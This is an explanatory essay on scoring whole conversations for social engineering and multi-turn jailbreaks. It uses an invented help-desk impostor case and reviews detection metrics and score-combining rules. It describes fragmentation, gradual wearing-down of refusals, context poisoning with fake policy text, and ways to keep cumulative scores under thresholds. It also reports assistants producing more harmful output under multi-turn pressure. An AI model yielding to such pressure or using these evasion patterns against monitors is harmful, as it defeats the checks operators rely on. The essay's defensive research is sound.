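# Detecting Deception and Social Engineering Across Multi-Turn Conversations with a Separate Scoring Stage

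## How a conversation can be harmful when no single message is

Social engineering is manipulating a person or an AI model into giving information, money, access or help. Some of it takes a single message, such as a fake delivery notice with a link, but much of it takes a conversation, in which the manipulator tells a story, answers questions, and asks for what they want only once the target has accepted the story. When the story rests on an invented identity, role or reason, this is usually called pretexting. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, reports that attackers got in through pretexting in 6 percent of breaches and through phishing in 16 percent.

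AI agents can be targets too. Companies now let them look up accounts, issue refunds and change records, so a customer can try to deceive an agent with a plausible story. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated shop. A simulated customer tries to talk the shop's agent into doing something the shop's policy forbids, using a story that could make the request look reasonable to the agent at that moment.

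Most safety filters for chat systems check one message at a time, or one message with its reply. Such a filter can approve every message in a conversation that leads to an outcome it would never have approved. *Temporal Context Awareness* (Kulkarni and Namer, 2025) and *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) both start from this problem.

In an invented case, someone opens a chat with a company's help desk, writes that she started in the accounts team on Monday, and asks whether this is the right place for questions about logging in. In her second message she gives her name and the staff number from her welcome letter. In the third she says she changed phones at the weekend and asks how people usually update the number that login codes go to. The desk replies that her manager has to sign a form. In the fourth she explains that her manager is traveling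 and that her first training session starts at two. In the fifth she asks whether the desk could add the new number to her account for now if she sends the form that afternoon, and the desk adds it. In the sixth she asks for a code to check that everything works. The name and staff number belong to a real new employee, but the phone belongs to someone else, who can now log in as her.

Any of these six messages could pass through a help desk's queue without raising suspicion. The request for a code is probably the most ordinary, since help desks get it all day, and it is also the one that does the damage. The harm comes from how the messages build on each other. The desk changes the contact record for someone whose identity nobody has checked, while the one person who could confirm the change is out of reach and the paperwork is left for later. It then sends a secret code to the new number.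 Had the number not been changed, the code would have gone to the real employee's phone. If the sender had changed the number but never requested a code, the desk would have had a wrong number on file, which the missing form might well have exposed by evening.

### A scorer apart from the speakers

A scorer is a rule, a classifier or a language model that rates a conversation for risk in a step separate from writing the replies. The separation is a design choice, and there is an obvious alternative, which is to ask the assistant to watch out for itself. *TRACE* (2026) contains a prompt of that type. It instructs the assistant to review the full history before every answer, to look for authority claims or fictional framings that earlier messages have set up, and to notice when a request it has already refused comes back in new packaging. The same model then does the judging and the answering,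 and whatever has worn down the one may have worn down the other. A separate scorer has written none of the earlier replies. Its operator can also set its threshold, log its output and replace it without touching the assistant. (If the scorer is itself a language model, it still reads the manipulator's words, so it isn't immune.)

A scorer can run before the reply, after it, or offline over stored logs. Before the reply, it rates the conversation up to the newest message and can stop the answer from being written. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), which studies picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only across several panels, recommends that the provider keep the user's inputs in order and evaluate their accumulated meaning before generating the next image. This works only if the provider holds the whole session. After the reply, the scorer can also rate what the target gave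 away. The monitoring loop that Mishra and colleagues describe takes in each prompt together with its reply, and a high score can trigger a warning, an extra identity step, a switch to a more cautious model or the end of the session. If the reply has already been sent, though, the response to a high score comes one reply late, and holding the reply until the score arrives delays the conversation. An offline scorer can be slow and expensive, and it can find patterns that nobody noticed, but it runs too late to stop the target from giving away a login code.

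The scorer's input matters more than its place in the system. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) represents a conversation as a sequence of turns *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ, where the prefix at turn *t* is everything up to and including *x*ₜ. Turn-level scoring rates *x*ₜ without the turns before it. Cumulative scoring rates the prefix, either by combining the scores of the separate turns or by reading the history itself. In the help desk example, a formula for combining scores receives only six low numbers, while a scorer that reads the history can detect that the code is going to a phone number added ten minutes earlier.

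In that notation each message is a turn, whoever wrote it, but Mishra and colleagues count a user's message plus the reply to it as one turn. The help-desk chat, with a reply to each of the six messages, is therefore twelve turns long by the first count and six by the second. Any figure for how fast a scorer reacts depends on which definition is used.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) had a language model rate each pair of user message and reply on a three-point scale. It deliberately withheld the earlier turns so that a bad early reply would not affect the rating of a later one. This is a sensible way to judge whether a reply suited the message it answered. But the rater also received a full description of the scenario, including the expected outcome. A scorer in live use has no such description, and the earlier turns are often its only source of context.

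### Hits, misses and false alarms

An operator turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold. The simplest policy for turn-level scores is the any-turn rule, which flags a conversation as soon as one turn passes the threshold. Any rule's results on a set of labeled conversations fit into a table of four counts. The numbers below are invented, for a scorer run on 1,000 conversations, 20 of them harmful.

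| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful conversations that the scorer does not flag, here 5 of 20, or 25 percent. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, 15 of 20, or 75 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 15 of 64, or about 23 percent.

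Precision is the only one of these measures that depends on how common harm is, as long as the conversations themselves stay similar. On a test set of 1,000 conversations, half of them harmful, the same scorer flags 375 harmful conversations and 25 harmless ones, a precision of 94 percent. On traffic with one harmful conversation in a thousand, its precision drops to about 1.5 percent, so a reviewer would open about 67 flagged conversations to find one harmful one. For this reason, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose that evaluators always report precision with the base rate they assume for deployment.

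AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, a scorer can have a perfect AUROC and still be useless at the threshold it runs with. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, one stripped-down model reached an AUROC of 1 even though every harmless session also scored above its threshold.

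Time to detection is the number of turns that pass before the scorer raises an alarm. Mishra and colleagues use a similar name, "time-to-detect", for the number of turns *remaining* after the alarm, so a larger number is better. In an eight-turn session, two turns remaining equals a time to detection of six. An alarm also has to come before the target acts. Ho and colleagues give a defense no credit for flagging an attack after the recipient has complied. In the help desk example, the last chance to raise an alarm is after the sixth message and before the code is sent.

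All of these measures depend on knowing which conversations are harmful. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* points out that datasets for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules) define the label differently. Some count a conversation as harmful if the user attempted a jailbreak, others only if the assistant gave in. Automatic judges disagree as well. *Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of harmful requests split over several turns, applied three judges to the same dialogues with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. GPT-4 itself, acting as judge, flagged 39 percent of the dialogues as harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged about 9 percent, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none. A miss rate would therefore differ greatly depending on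 which judge supplied the labels.

The choice of harmless conversations matters about as much. If the harmful ones are all long chats about passwords and the harmless ones are short chats about recipes, a scorer can separate them by topic or length without learning anything about manipulation. A benign twin, which is a harmless conversation matched to a harmful one in topic and length, guards against this. For the help-desk chat, the twin would be the same kind of request from the person who really did start on Monday.

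### Five ways harm builds up

Mishra and colleagues group the ways acceptable turns can add up to harm into five types. They offer the list as a starting point and haven't shown that the types are mutually exclusive. The help-desk chat mixes at least two. The types are still useful because each requires a scorer to remember something different, though each also has a harmless version in everyday life.

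A person can get help with a forbidden task by asking for it in parts. A student whose teacher forbids him to have his essay written for him might ask a friend for an outline on Monday, an opening paragraph on Tuesday, and sentences to link his sections on Wednesday, without ever asking for the whole essay. Mishra and colleagues call the harmful version a fragmentation attack. Each answer is fine alone, but together they make up a procedure that the assistant would have refused to give in one piece. A filter that checks the answers one by one doesn't evaluate the procedure they form.

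Splitting a request affects the target model as well as the filter. When Zhou and colleagues put the separate sub-questions back into one message, the share of GPT-4's output that the GPT-4 judge called harmful fell from 39 percent to about 10 percent. The questions were the same, so something about asking them one at a time had raised that share. The models in that experiment are old now, but *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in all three assistants it tested. A simulated user who pursued a harmful aim over several turns drew far more harmful output than a single message that stated the aim outright, even from models that had seemed robust against the single message.

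Gradual manipulation pursues a harmful aim through a series of small steps, each of which seems acceptable after the last. In a chat with an AI model, the user may keep returning to a request that the model has refused, call it hypothetical or say that it is for research, and reward partial answers. The request stays much the same, but the model resists it less. Part of the evidence is therefore in the model's replies, and a scorer that reads only the user's messages can miss it. Mishra and colleagues call this behavioral conditioning and track whether refusals become rarer over a window of recent turns. This signal is slow because the window has to fill first.

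Disclosures that are harmless separately can reveal something private together. A colleague mentions over lunch that her birthday falls on midsummer's day. Weeks later she says that she turned 40 in the year she joined the firm, and the firm's website gives that year. Anyone who heard both remarks can now work out her full date of birth, though she never stated it. Privacy researchers have studied this kind of leak in databases for decades. To detect it in conversation, a scorer has to track what has already been disclosed, per person or per account. Unlike in the example of the student's essay, the result is a fact about somebody rather than a set of steps.

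The goal of a conversation can drift. Two friends might start by discussing a bicycle repair, move on to cycle routes, and end up booking a holiday, with each change of subject following from the one before. A harmful conversation can begin with routine help, such as explaining a company policy, and move through troubleshooting questions to a way around that policy. The request changes, but the target may never become more compliant than it was at the start. A scorer can measure how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, but honest conversations often drift too, and Mishra and colleagues treat this distance as a weak signal that should not trigger an alarm by itself.

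A false premise introduced early in a conversation can cause problems later. Suppose someone tells a friend in good faith that a dinner is on Friday, when it is on Thursday. The friend then books a taxi and a babysitter for Friday. Each decision is sound given the premise, so checking them one at a time would find no fault. Mishra and colleagues call the harmful version context poisoning. In their example, a user inserts text made to look like policy into the chat history, and the model later treats it as settled. The supposed new employee's opening line works in much the same way, because the desk acts on her claim about who she is without ever deciding that it is true.

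### A formal definition

Mishra and colleagues give the common pattern the name conversational risk accumulation and define it exactly. A session *S* is a list of turns *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, each of them a user's message with its reply. The label *y*(*S*) is 1 if the session as a whole violates a given policy and 0 if it doesn't. A turn-level scorer *g* assigns each turn a risk between 0 and 1 from that turn alone. A second scorer, *G*, rates the turn with all the earlier turns in view. The session shows accumulated risk if three conditions hold:

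1. *y*(*S*) = 1, so the session is harmful.
2. The highest value of *g*(*t*ᵢ) over all turns is below the turn threshold *τ*.
3. There is some history-using scorer *G* whose highest value over the session reaches the session threshold *θ*.

Suppose a turn-level scorer gives the six help-desk turns 0.02, 0.04, 0.20, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.05, with *τ* at 0.5. The any-turn rule does not flag the conversation, and the turn that releases the code gets one of the lowest scores. A scorer that also uses the conversation history might reach 0.60 at the fifth turn and 0.85 at the sixth. With *θ* at 0.7, it flags the conversation at turn six, which is soon enough if the desk waits for the score before it sends anything.

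The second condition makes the definition relative to a particular scorer and threshold. If the operator lowers *τ* to 0.3, the fifth turn, the request to skip the form for now, trips the any-turn rule, so the same session no longer counts as accumulated risk. At that threshold, the rule also flags many honest people who ask a help desk to bend a procedure. So "no single message is harmful" means that this scorer rates no single message as harmful at a threshold its operator can tolerate.

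Taken literally, the third condition requires almost nothing, because a scorer that gives every conversation the top score would satisfy it. Presumably, *G* must also score harmless sessions below *θ*. But a harmful session can look innocent both turn by turn and as a whole if nothing in the transcript distinguishes it from an honest one. Such a session fails the condition under this stricter reading, so the definition doesn't count it as accumulated risk. The definition therefore excludes exactly the conversations that no scorer could catch. A test set that followed it strictly would contain none of them, so a low miss rate on that set wouldn't indicate how many exist outside it.

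### When the pretext is consistent

The help-desk chat may be one of those conversations. People do change phones the weekend before a new job, managers do travel, and a real new employee could send the same six messages word for word. Any scorer that uses only the text gives both conversations the same score, so it flags both the impostor and the employee or neither, and its AUROC over a set of such pairs is 0.5.

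By Bayes' rule, reading a conversation multiplies the odds that it is harmful by a ratio, which is how likely an impostor is to write these words divided by how likely an honest person is to write them. If the ratio is one, reading the conversation does not change the odds.

Many impostors are less careful than that, and the text does help detect them. Ho and colleagues work through a five-turn video call, which they wrote based on reported frauds. In it, a supposed chief executive wants an urgent transfer, proposes skipping the approval process, and brushes off an employee who would like to check with the finance chief. They note that each tactic is common in legitimate business, and that the warning sign is several occurring together and intensifying. They would label a call on three points: whether the claimed identity and authority are valid, whether the conversation fits normal procedure,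 and whether pressure tactics accumulate. They say only the pressure tactics can be labeled from the transcript alone. Judging whether the conversation fits procedure requires knowing the procedure and the prior history, and judging identity requires independent records or a check outside the call. How well annotators would agree on real fraud calls is still untested. The call is also a fairly easy example because the caller openly refuses verification, whereas the help-desk impostor only mentions that her manager is away.

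A scorer that knows the rules can catch more attacks without determining who is speaking. In 2023 intruders got into the network of Clorox, the American cleaning-products maker, and the company later sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes partial transcripts from the suit in which a caller says he has no password and can't connect, and the agent offers to provide one. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without first verifying their identity. Cognizant disputes the blame and says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services, which it reasonably performed. If the suit presents the transcripts accurately, a scorer could have flagged a password reset with no identity check before it, without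 judging whether the caller was lying. Rules also help in the tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, where the attacking customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval, and the honest counterpart wants a refund to a gift card already on the account. A scorer can use the policy to tell these requests apart, whoever is asking.

That approach fails once the impostor passes the check. HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity center, reports callers who posed as finance staff and gave the last four digits of the employee's social security number, the correct corporate ID and other personal details, probably drawn from networking sites and earlier data breaches. They said their phone was broken, and the help desk enrolled a new device for them. A transcript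 of such a call would show the help desk asking its questions and getting the right answers. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes the same problem in text messages. The system's first version judged messages on their content and failed to detect common phishing messages, which had professional wording, a familiar brand and real links to the brand's own site; only the phone number or email address was false. The developers added a separate step that verifies the sender.

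For a help desk, the equivalent step is a call-back. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) specifies that the check must go through a contact stored beforehand, never through a number or link that came up in the conversation. In the invented case, this rules out the only number the new employee is offering. HC3 likewise recommends calling the number on record, and warns that the caller may claim to be too busy to pick up. An honest employee who has changed numbers may not pick up either, so a failed call-back proves little. HC3 mentions that the desk can also contact her supervisor or have her come in person, and both options suit her better. NCSC New Zealand's *Attack on the helpdesk* adds that staff need to know in advance what to do with callers who can't verify themselves, since they may plead urgency, invoke an angry boss or play the sound of a crying baby.

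Sometimes the history that would expose an impostor is in another conversation. A July 2025 update to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory on the criminal group of that name, notes that the group often spreads its approach over several calls. In the early calls, the group only tries to learn what steps a password reset takes. It then calls employees and the help desk to collect the details those steps require, and asks for the reset only once it has them. If a cumulative scorer starts over with each call, the person asking for the reset would look like a well-prepared employee.

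A person receiving a phone call can be in the same position as the scorer. *BVI* (Pothapala, Singh and colleagues, 2026) considers a call from a bank's fraud team, which can sound identical whether it is honest or dishonest. The recipient has only the voice and the script to judge by, and both are now easy to fake. *BVI* proposes that the caller prove cryptographically that a registered organization issued a credential for this call. It also includes a detector for synthetic speech, which can remove a "verified" mark but never grant one, because its error rate against a forger's chosen tool is high and nobody can know it in advance. A text scorer at the help desk could reasonably work under the same restriction, so that a high score holds the code back until someone has made the call, but a low score never replaces the call.

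## What theory says about rules for combining message scores

A formula that combines turn scores takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can check it by hand. Arithmetic alone is enough to work out much of what such formulas can and can't do.

Each of the six messages in the help-desk chat counts as one turn. A turn-level scorer that tends to give fairly high scores might give each message 0.4, and the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.7.

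### The highest score and the average

The simplest rule takes the highest turn score so far. This is equivalent to the any-turn rule, since some turn passes the threshold exactly when the highest-scoring one does. Here the highest score is 0.4, so there is no alarm, and the average is also 0.4. A hundred more messages at 0.4 would change neither number, although most people would find the hundredth slightly odd request more worrying than the first.

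Giving later messages more weight does not help. Let the turn scores be *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, let the weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ be zero or more with at least one above zero, and let *M* be the highest score. Each *s*ᵢ is at most *M*, so each *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ is at most *w*ᵢ*M*. Adding these up gives

*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ ≤ *M* (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ),

and dividing both sides by the sum of the weights shows that the weighted average is at most *M*. At the same threshold, then, a weighted average never flags a conversation that the any-turn rule would miss.

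In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) calls this limit the weighted-average ceiling. Corll wrote nine attack conversations by hand and averaged each conversation's turn scores, with weights that rose steadily from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. In five of the nine, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, yet the averages were between 0.3 and 0.5, well below the alarm threshold of 0.7.

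An operator could give the average its own lower threshold, say 0.35, which would flag the help-desk chat. That removes the ceiling, but the average still doesn't depend on conversation length, so one message at 0.4 scores the same as twenty at 0.4. Averaging also dilutes high scores. One message at 0.9 and five at zero average 0.15.

The ceiling also applies to a weighted average of different signals at the same turn. Mishra and colleagues tried one that combined drift from the opening topic, accumulated disclosures and softening refusals, but it reached an AUROC of only about 0.60 on a reworded version of their benchmark. They keep it to explain scores and use a trained network for detection.

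### The cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule for noticing that a production process had shifted. Applied to a conversation, it is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*), starting from *S*(0) = 0.

Here *x*(*t*) is the score of turn *t*, and *k* is an allowance, usually set at or a little above what a harmless turn scores. The sum rises when a turn scores above *k* and falls when it scores below *k*. It never falls below zero, so a long harmless opening does not offset high scores later.

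With *k* at 0.25, each help-desk message adds 0.15. The sum rises through 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75, and it triggers the alarm at the fifth message, in which the supposed employee asks the desk to add her new number before the form arrives. If the desk waits for the score before acting, the number on file stays unchanged. An isolated message at 0.9 raises the sum to 0.65, which doesn't trigger the alarm, and three messages at zero then return the sum to zero.

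The table shows the result of each of the three rules for both cases and for the lower scores the same chat received in the earlier example of accumulated risk. The alarm threshold is 0.7 throughout.

| Scores of the six messages | Highest score | Average | Highest cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 six times | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90, alarm at the fifth message |
| 0.9 once, then 0 five times | 0.90, alarm at the first message | 0.15 | 0.65 |
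| 0.02, 0.04, 0.20, 0.10, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

In the last row, only one message scores above the allowance, so there is little to add up. Lowering *k* would help with that chat but cause false alarms in others. If harmless turns average 0.3 and *k* is 0.25, the sum grows by about 0.05 a turn, and an honest conversation sets off the alarm around its fourteenth message. If *k* is 0.4, the chat in the first row never registers.

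Harmless messages also lower the running total under this rule. That makes sense when a target's resistance is being worn down, because a long stretch of ordinary conversation may well mean that the pressure has stopped, but not when private details are adding up to an identity, because a birthday disclosed forty messages ago is still disclosed. A patient manipulator can also keep the total low by alternating messages that score 0.4 with harmless ones that score zero. Each harmless message subtracts 0.25, which is more than a message at 0.4 adds, so the total never rises above 0.15.

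*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that Page's rule is close to the best possible. Among all rules that run for at least a given average time before a false alarm, it has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a real change, in the limit where false alarms become very rare. The classical version of the theory assumes that the observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. It also takes *x*(*t*) to be the logarithm of how many times likelier the observation is after the change than before it. Nobody knows those distributions for manipulators, and the messages in a chat depend heavily on one another. The theorem is a good reason to try the rule on conversations, but it doesn't show how well the rule will work there.

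Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to jailbreaks in *SafeDream*. A small network scores each turn's risk from the internal activations of a language model that has processed the conversation so far. They convert the score *r* to log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), and set *k* to the average log-odds in harmless conversations. On this scale a score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2 and 0.99 becomes about 4.6, so one nearly certain turn can outweigh several doubtful ones. With raw scores, a turn can add at most 1 − *k*.

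They also ran the system without the cumulative sum. The test conversations came from XGuard-Train, a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, for which they had benign counterparts written. The full system flagged 88.7 percent of the attacks and 7.9 percent of the harmless conversations. Without the cumulative sum, it flagged 93.8 percent of the attacks and 13.8 percent of the harmless conversations, and its alarms came an average of 1.49 turns before the model complied, rather than 1.11. The cumulative sum roughly halved the false alarms, but the system missed more attacks and raised its alarms later. The comparison gives only one operating point for each version, so it's unclear whether raising the threshold of the version without the sum would have done as well.

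### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the help-desk chat as a whole, also works one message at a time. Each message multiplies the odds of an attack by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an attacker is than an ordinary user to send it. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, so the starting odds are 1 to 999, and each message has a ratio of 2. After six messages the odds are 64 to 999, a probability of about 6 percent. After ten they are 1,024 to 999, or about 51 percent.

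Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each message adds ln 2. The result is closely related to Page's classical rule, which adds the same quantities but resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative.

The multiplication is correct only if the messages are independent once the type of sender is fixed, and in a conversation they rarely are. In the first help-desk message she writes that she has just joined, and much of the rest follows naturally from that. If honest newcomers who open this way are exactly as likely as impostors to send the other five messages, only the first message is evidence. The odds after six messages are then 2 to 999, and the probability is 0.2 percent. Multiplying as if the messages were independent overstates that probability thirtyfold.

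Dependence can also hide evidence. Honest people change their phone numbers and request login codes. Suppose each request, looked at alone, is as common among honest people as among impostors, so each has a ratio of one. A number change without the form, followed within minutes by a request for a code to the new number, could still be far more common among impostors. Multiplying the two ratios would still give one, which leaves out the evidence from the combination.

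The calculation can be done exactly without assuming that messages are independent. Each message gets a ratio: the probability that an attacker would send it *given everything said before*, divided by the same probability for an honest person. The product of these ratios is the correct likelihood ratio for the whole conversation, however the messages depend on each other. But turn-level scoring can't supply these ratios, because computing each one requires reading the history, which the combining rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

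In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept the independence assumption and try to limit the errors it causes. They study AI agents that post on a social network for bots, some with a hidden purpose such as covert advertising or coaxing out passwords. A language model acts as moderator and asks a suspected agent up to three questions. After each answer, it computes how probable that wording would be under each of five possible intents and updates the probability of each intent. The method treats the answers as independent given the intent, "even though they come from the same conversation".

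They temper the updates by multiplying the average evidence per token (a token is a word or part of one) by 15.4, a weight they fitted to training data. An answer of 100 tokens therefore counts as if it held about 15 tokens' worth of independent evidence. However, they fitted the weight to the moderator's beliefs after a single question, so it corrects for overcounting within an answer but not across answers. Overcounting across answers can't grow much with three answers at most, but it could matter a good deal in a chat of twenty or thirty turns.

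### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's own remedy for the ceiling is a formula for proxies, the programs that sit between an application and a language model and inspect each request on its way through. A proxy of this type has to decide almost instantly and without consulting another language model. Corll's version searches each user message for fixed text patterns in several categories, each with its own weight. Attempts to give the model a new role weigh 0.5, planting instructions for later 0.4, and claims of someone else's authorization and probing of limits 0.3 each. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The score of the conversation is then

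score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns that match anything + 0.15 × number of categories beyond the first + bonuses,

again with a maximum of 1, and the proxy blocks the request at 0.7 or above. One bonus adds 0.2 when scores have risen over three or more turns in a row. The other adds 0.7 when a user keeps sending nearly the same message. That second bonus reaches the threshold without help from anything else, so a person who resubmits a lightly edited paragraph three times, hoping for a better answer, could be locked out without having written one suspicious word.

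Corll works through three conversations of four turns each:

- Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.3 give 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.4125, and the proxy lets the request through.
- Scores of 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5 from two different categories give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.875, and it blocks.
- Scores of 0.5 on all four turns from one category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and it blocks. The weighted average here is 0.5.

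If the six help-desk messages at 0.4 all matched the same category, their combined score would be 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85. They would reach that score by the second message, the earliest point at which Corll's scorer runs by default.

That early alarm is a little misleading about what the formula measures, because the share of matching turns is an average and doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. Two matching turns out of two count as much as twenty out of twenty. The formula can exceed the ceiling because it adds this share to the highest score, but harmless messages still dilute the share. Without the bonuses, a conversation that matches only a category of weight 0.5 needs matches on at least four ninths of its turns to reach 0.7, and one that matches only a category of weight 0.3 needs them on at least eight ninths.

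The formula also depends on turn scores often being exactly zero. Text patterns give many zeros because most messages match none of them. A classifier that outputs a probability almost never gives exactly zero, so every turn would count as a match and the share would always be 1. With a single category and no bonuses, the formula would then amount to the any-turn rule with its threshold lowered from 0.7 to 0.25.

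### Corll's test

Corll ran the formula on 10,654 conversations, 588 of them attacks. The formula flagged 534 of the attacks (90.8 percent recall) and 121 of the 10,066 harmless conversations (a 1.20 percent false-positive rate). All the false positives came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They typically involved role-play, fiction with authority figures or questions about what AI can do.

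The false-positive rate is more believable than the recall, because nearly all the harmless conversations are real, though Corll kept only those in which every turn was labeled non-toxic. The attacks are mostly artificial. Nine are Corll's own, and Corll assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, choosing sentences from four of the categories that the formula scores. The recall of 90.8 percent on these conversations shows that the formula adds up matches sensibly when a conversation contains them, but it doesn't measure how many attacks contain any.

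The formula and the weighted average both had 0 percent recall on two other collections: SafeMTData, which contains attacks that escalate gradually, and conversations from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, which Corll used as examples of social engineering. Corll leaves both sets out of the main results, arguing that they test a different ability because the attackers use deliberately innocuous language and spotting them takes a model that understands meaning. That is a reasonable limit on scope, but it excludes gradual manipulation and social engineering, where harm builds up across harmless-looking messages.

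If a harmful and a harmless conversation produce the same list of message scores, every rule for combining those scores will treat them identically. For example, if every message in a deceptive conversation scores zero, no rule can distinguish it from the thousands of honest conversations with the same scores. A combining rule can only strengthen weak evidence that the scores already contain. Detecting evidence that the message-level scorer missed requires reading the messages together, which learned conversation scorers are designed to do.

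The paper also reports a sudden jump in recall. Corll varied the weight on the share of matching turns, which is 0.45 in the final formula, from 0.15 to 0.65 in steps of 0.025. Between 0.375 and 0.400, recall rose from 77.4 to 89.8 percent, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11 to 1.19 percent. Corll calls this a phase transition, but it follows from how the weights add up. Two of the categories have a weight of 0.3. An attack that matches one of them on every turn, and nothing else, scores 0.3 + 0.375 = 0.675 at the lower setting and 0.3 + 0.400 = 0.700 at the higher one, which is exactly the threshold. Roughly 70 attacks reached the threshold together because they all had the same score. If Corll had given those categories a weight of 0.35, the jump would have come at 0.35, so it isn't evidence of how persistent real attackers are.

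Corll probably tuned and tested the formula on the same conversations. The paper describes tuning on a validation set and reporting final results once, on a separate 20 percent of the data. But the final results cover 10,654 conversations, the total of all the collections the paper lists, and 20 percent of that would be about 2,130. The chart of the tuning runs gives the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, and its recall and false-positive rate at the chosen setting match those of the final test. The other possibility is that the paper misstates its counts. Any overlap probably inflated the results only modestly, because five adjustable numbers are too few to fit the details of ten thousand conversations. The way Corll built the attacks is the bigger reason for caution about the recall.

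### False alarms over many turns

Under the any-turn rule, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless conversation grows with its length. Suppose a turn-level scorer raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless turns, independently each time. The chance of no false alarm in a harmless conversation of 20 turns is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, so the rule flags about 18 percent of such conversations. At 50 turns, it flags about 39 percent.

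Real turns aren't independent, which helps the operator because false alarms bunch together in fewer conversations. A harmless conversation about computer security may score high on many of its turns, for example, while one about gardening never does. With a 1 percent false alarm rate at every turn, the share of harmless 20-turn conversations flagged can be anywhere from 1 percent, if the same conversations are flagged at every turn, to 20 percent, if no conversation is flagged twice. An operator therefore has to measure the rate per conversation as well as the rate per turn.

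*Who Drifted* (2026) shows how much repeated testing can raise the false alarm rate in a related problem, detecting when an AI system that grades other systems has changed its standards. A common method compares recent grades with a baseline after every new observation, using a statistical test with a nominal 5 percent chance of a false alarm. In streams of grades where nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75 percent of cases on one dataset and 67 percent on another.

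The same experiments include a remedy called an e-process. This is a running measure of evidence whose expected value stays at or below 1 as long as nothing is wrong, no matter when the observer decides to stop. The chance that it ever reaches 100 when nothing is wrong is therefore at most 1 percent. In the experiments, an e-process raised false alarms in about 3 percent of the unchanged streams. The running product of Bayesian ratios is an e-process if each ratio is correct given the history. An operator could then raise the alarm when the product reaches 100, and at most 1 percent of honest conversations would ever set it off, however long they ran. If each message doubles the product, it takes seven messages to reach that threshold. The guarantee fails if the operator multiplies turn-level ratios as though they were independent.

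A simpler fix is to choose the threshold by counting conversations instead of turns. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, collect *n* harmless conversations and count how many, *m*, would trip a given threshold at any point. They use the most sensitive threshold for which (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the chosen limit. With 999 conversations and a limit of 1 percent, at most nine may trip the threshold. The extra 1 accounts for the next conversation, which nobody has seen yet.

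This limits the false-positive rate on average over all the sets of conversations the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too sensitive. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps to the limit for all but a small, chosen fraction of possible sets. It requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data.

Both versions kept false alarms under control on conversations in which Anthropic's testers had tried to get harmful answers from a model. The scores came from Llama Guard, which read each conversation up to the current turn. But the share of harmful conversations detected leveled off below 80 percent, and Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only be as good as the signal it receives. They use the same threshold at every turn, so a long harmless conversation has more chances to cross it than a short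 one. If users started having longer conversations, the operator would need to set the threshold again.

### When attacks are rare

In Corll's test set, about 1 conversation in 18 is an attack, and 81.5 percent of the conversations the formula flags are attacks. Corll takes this precision as evidence that the patterns are specific enough for production use. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 conversations would contain 100 attacks. The formula would flag about 91 of them and about 1,200 of the 99,900 harmless conversations, so its precision would fall to about 7 percent.

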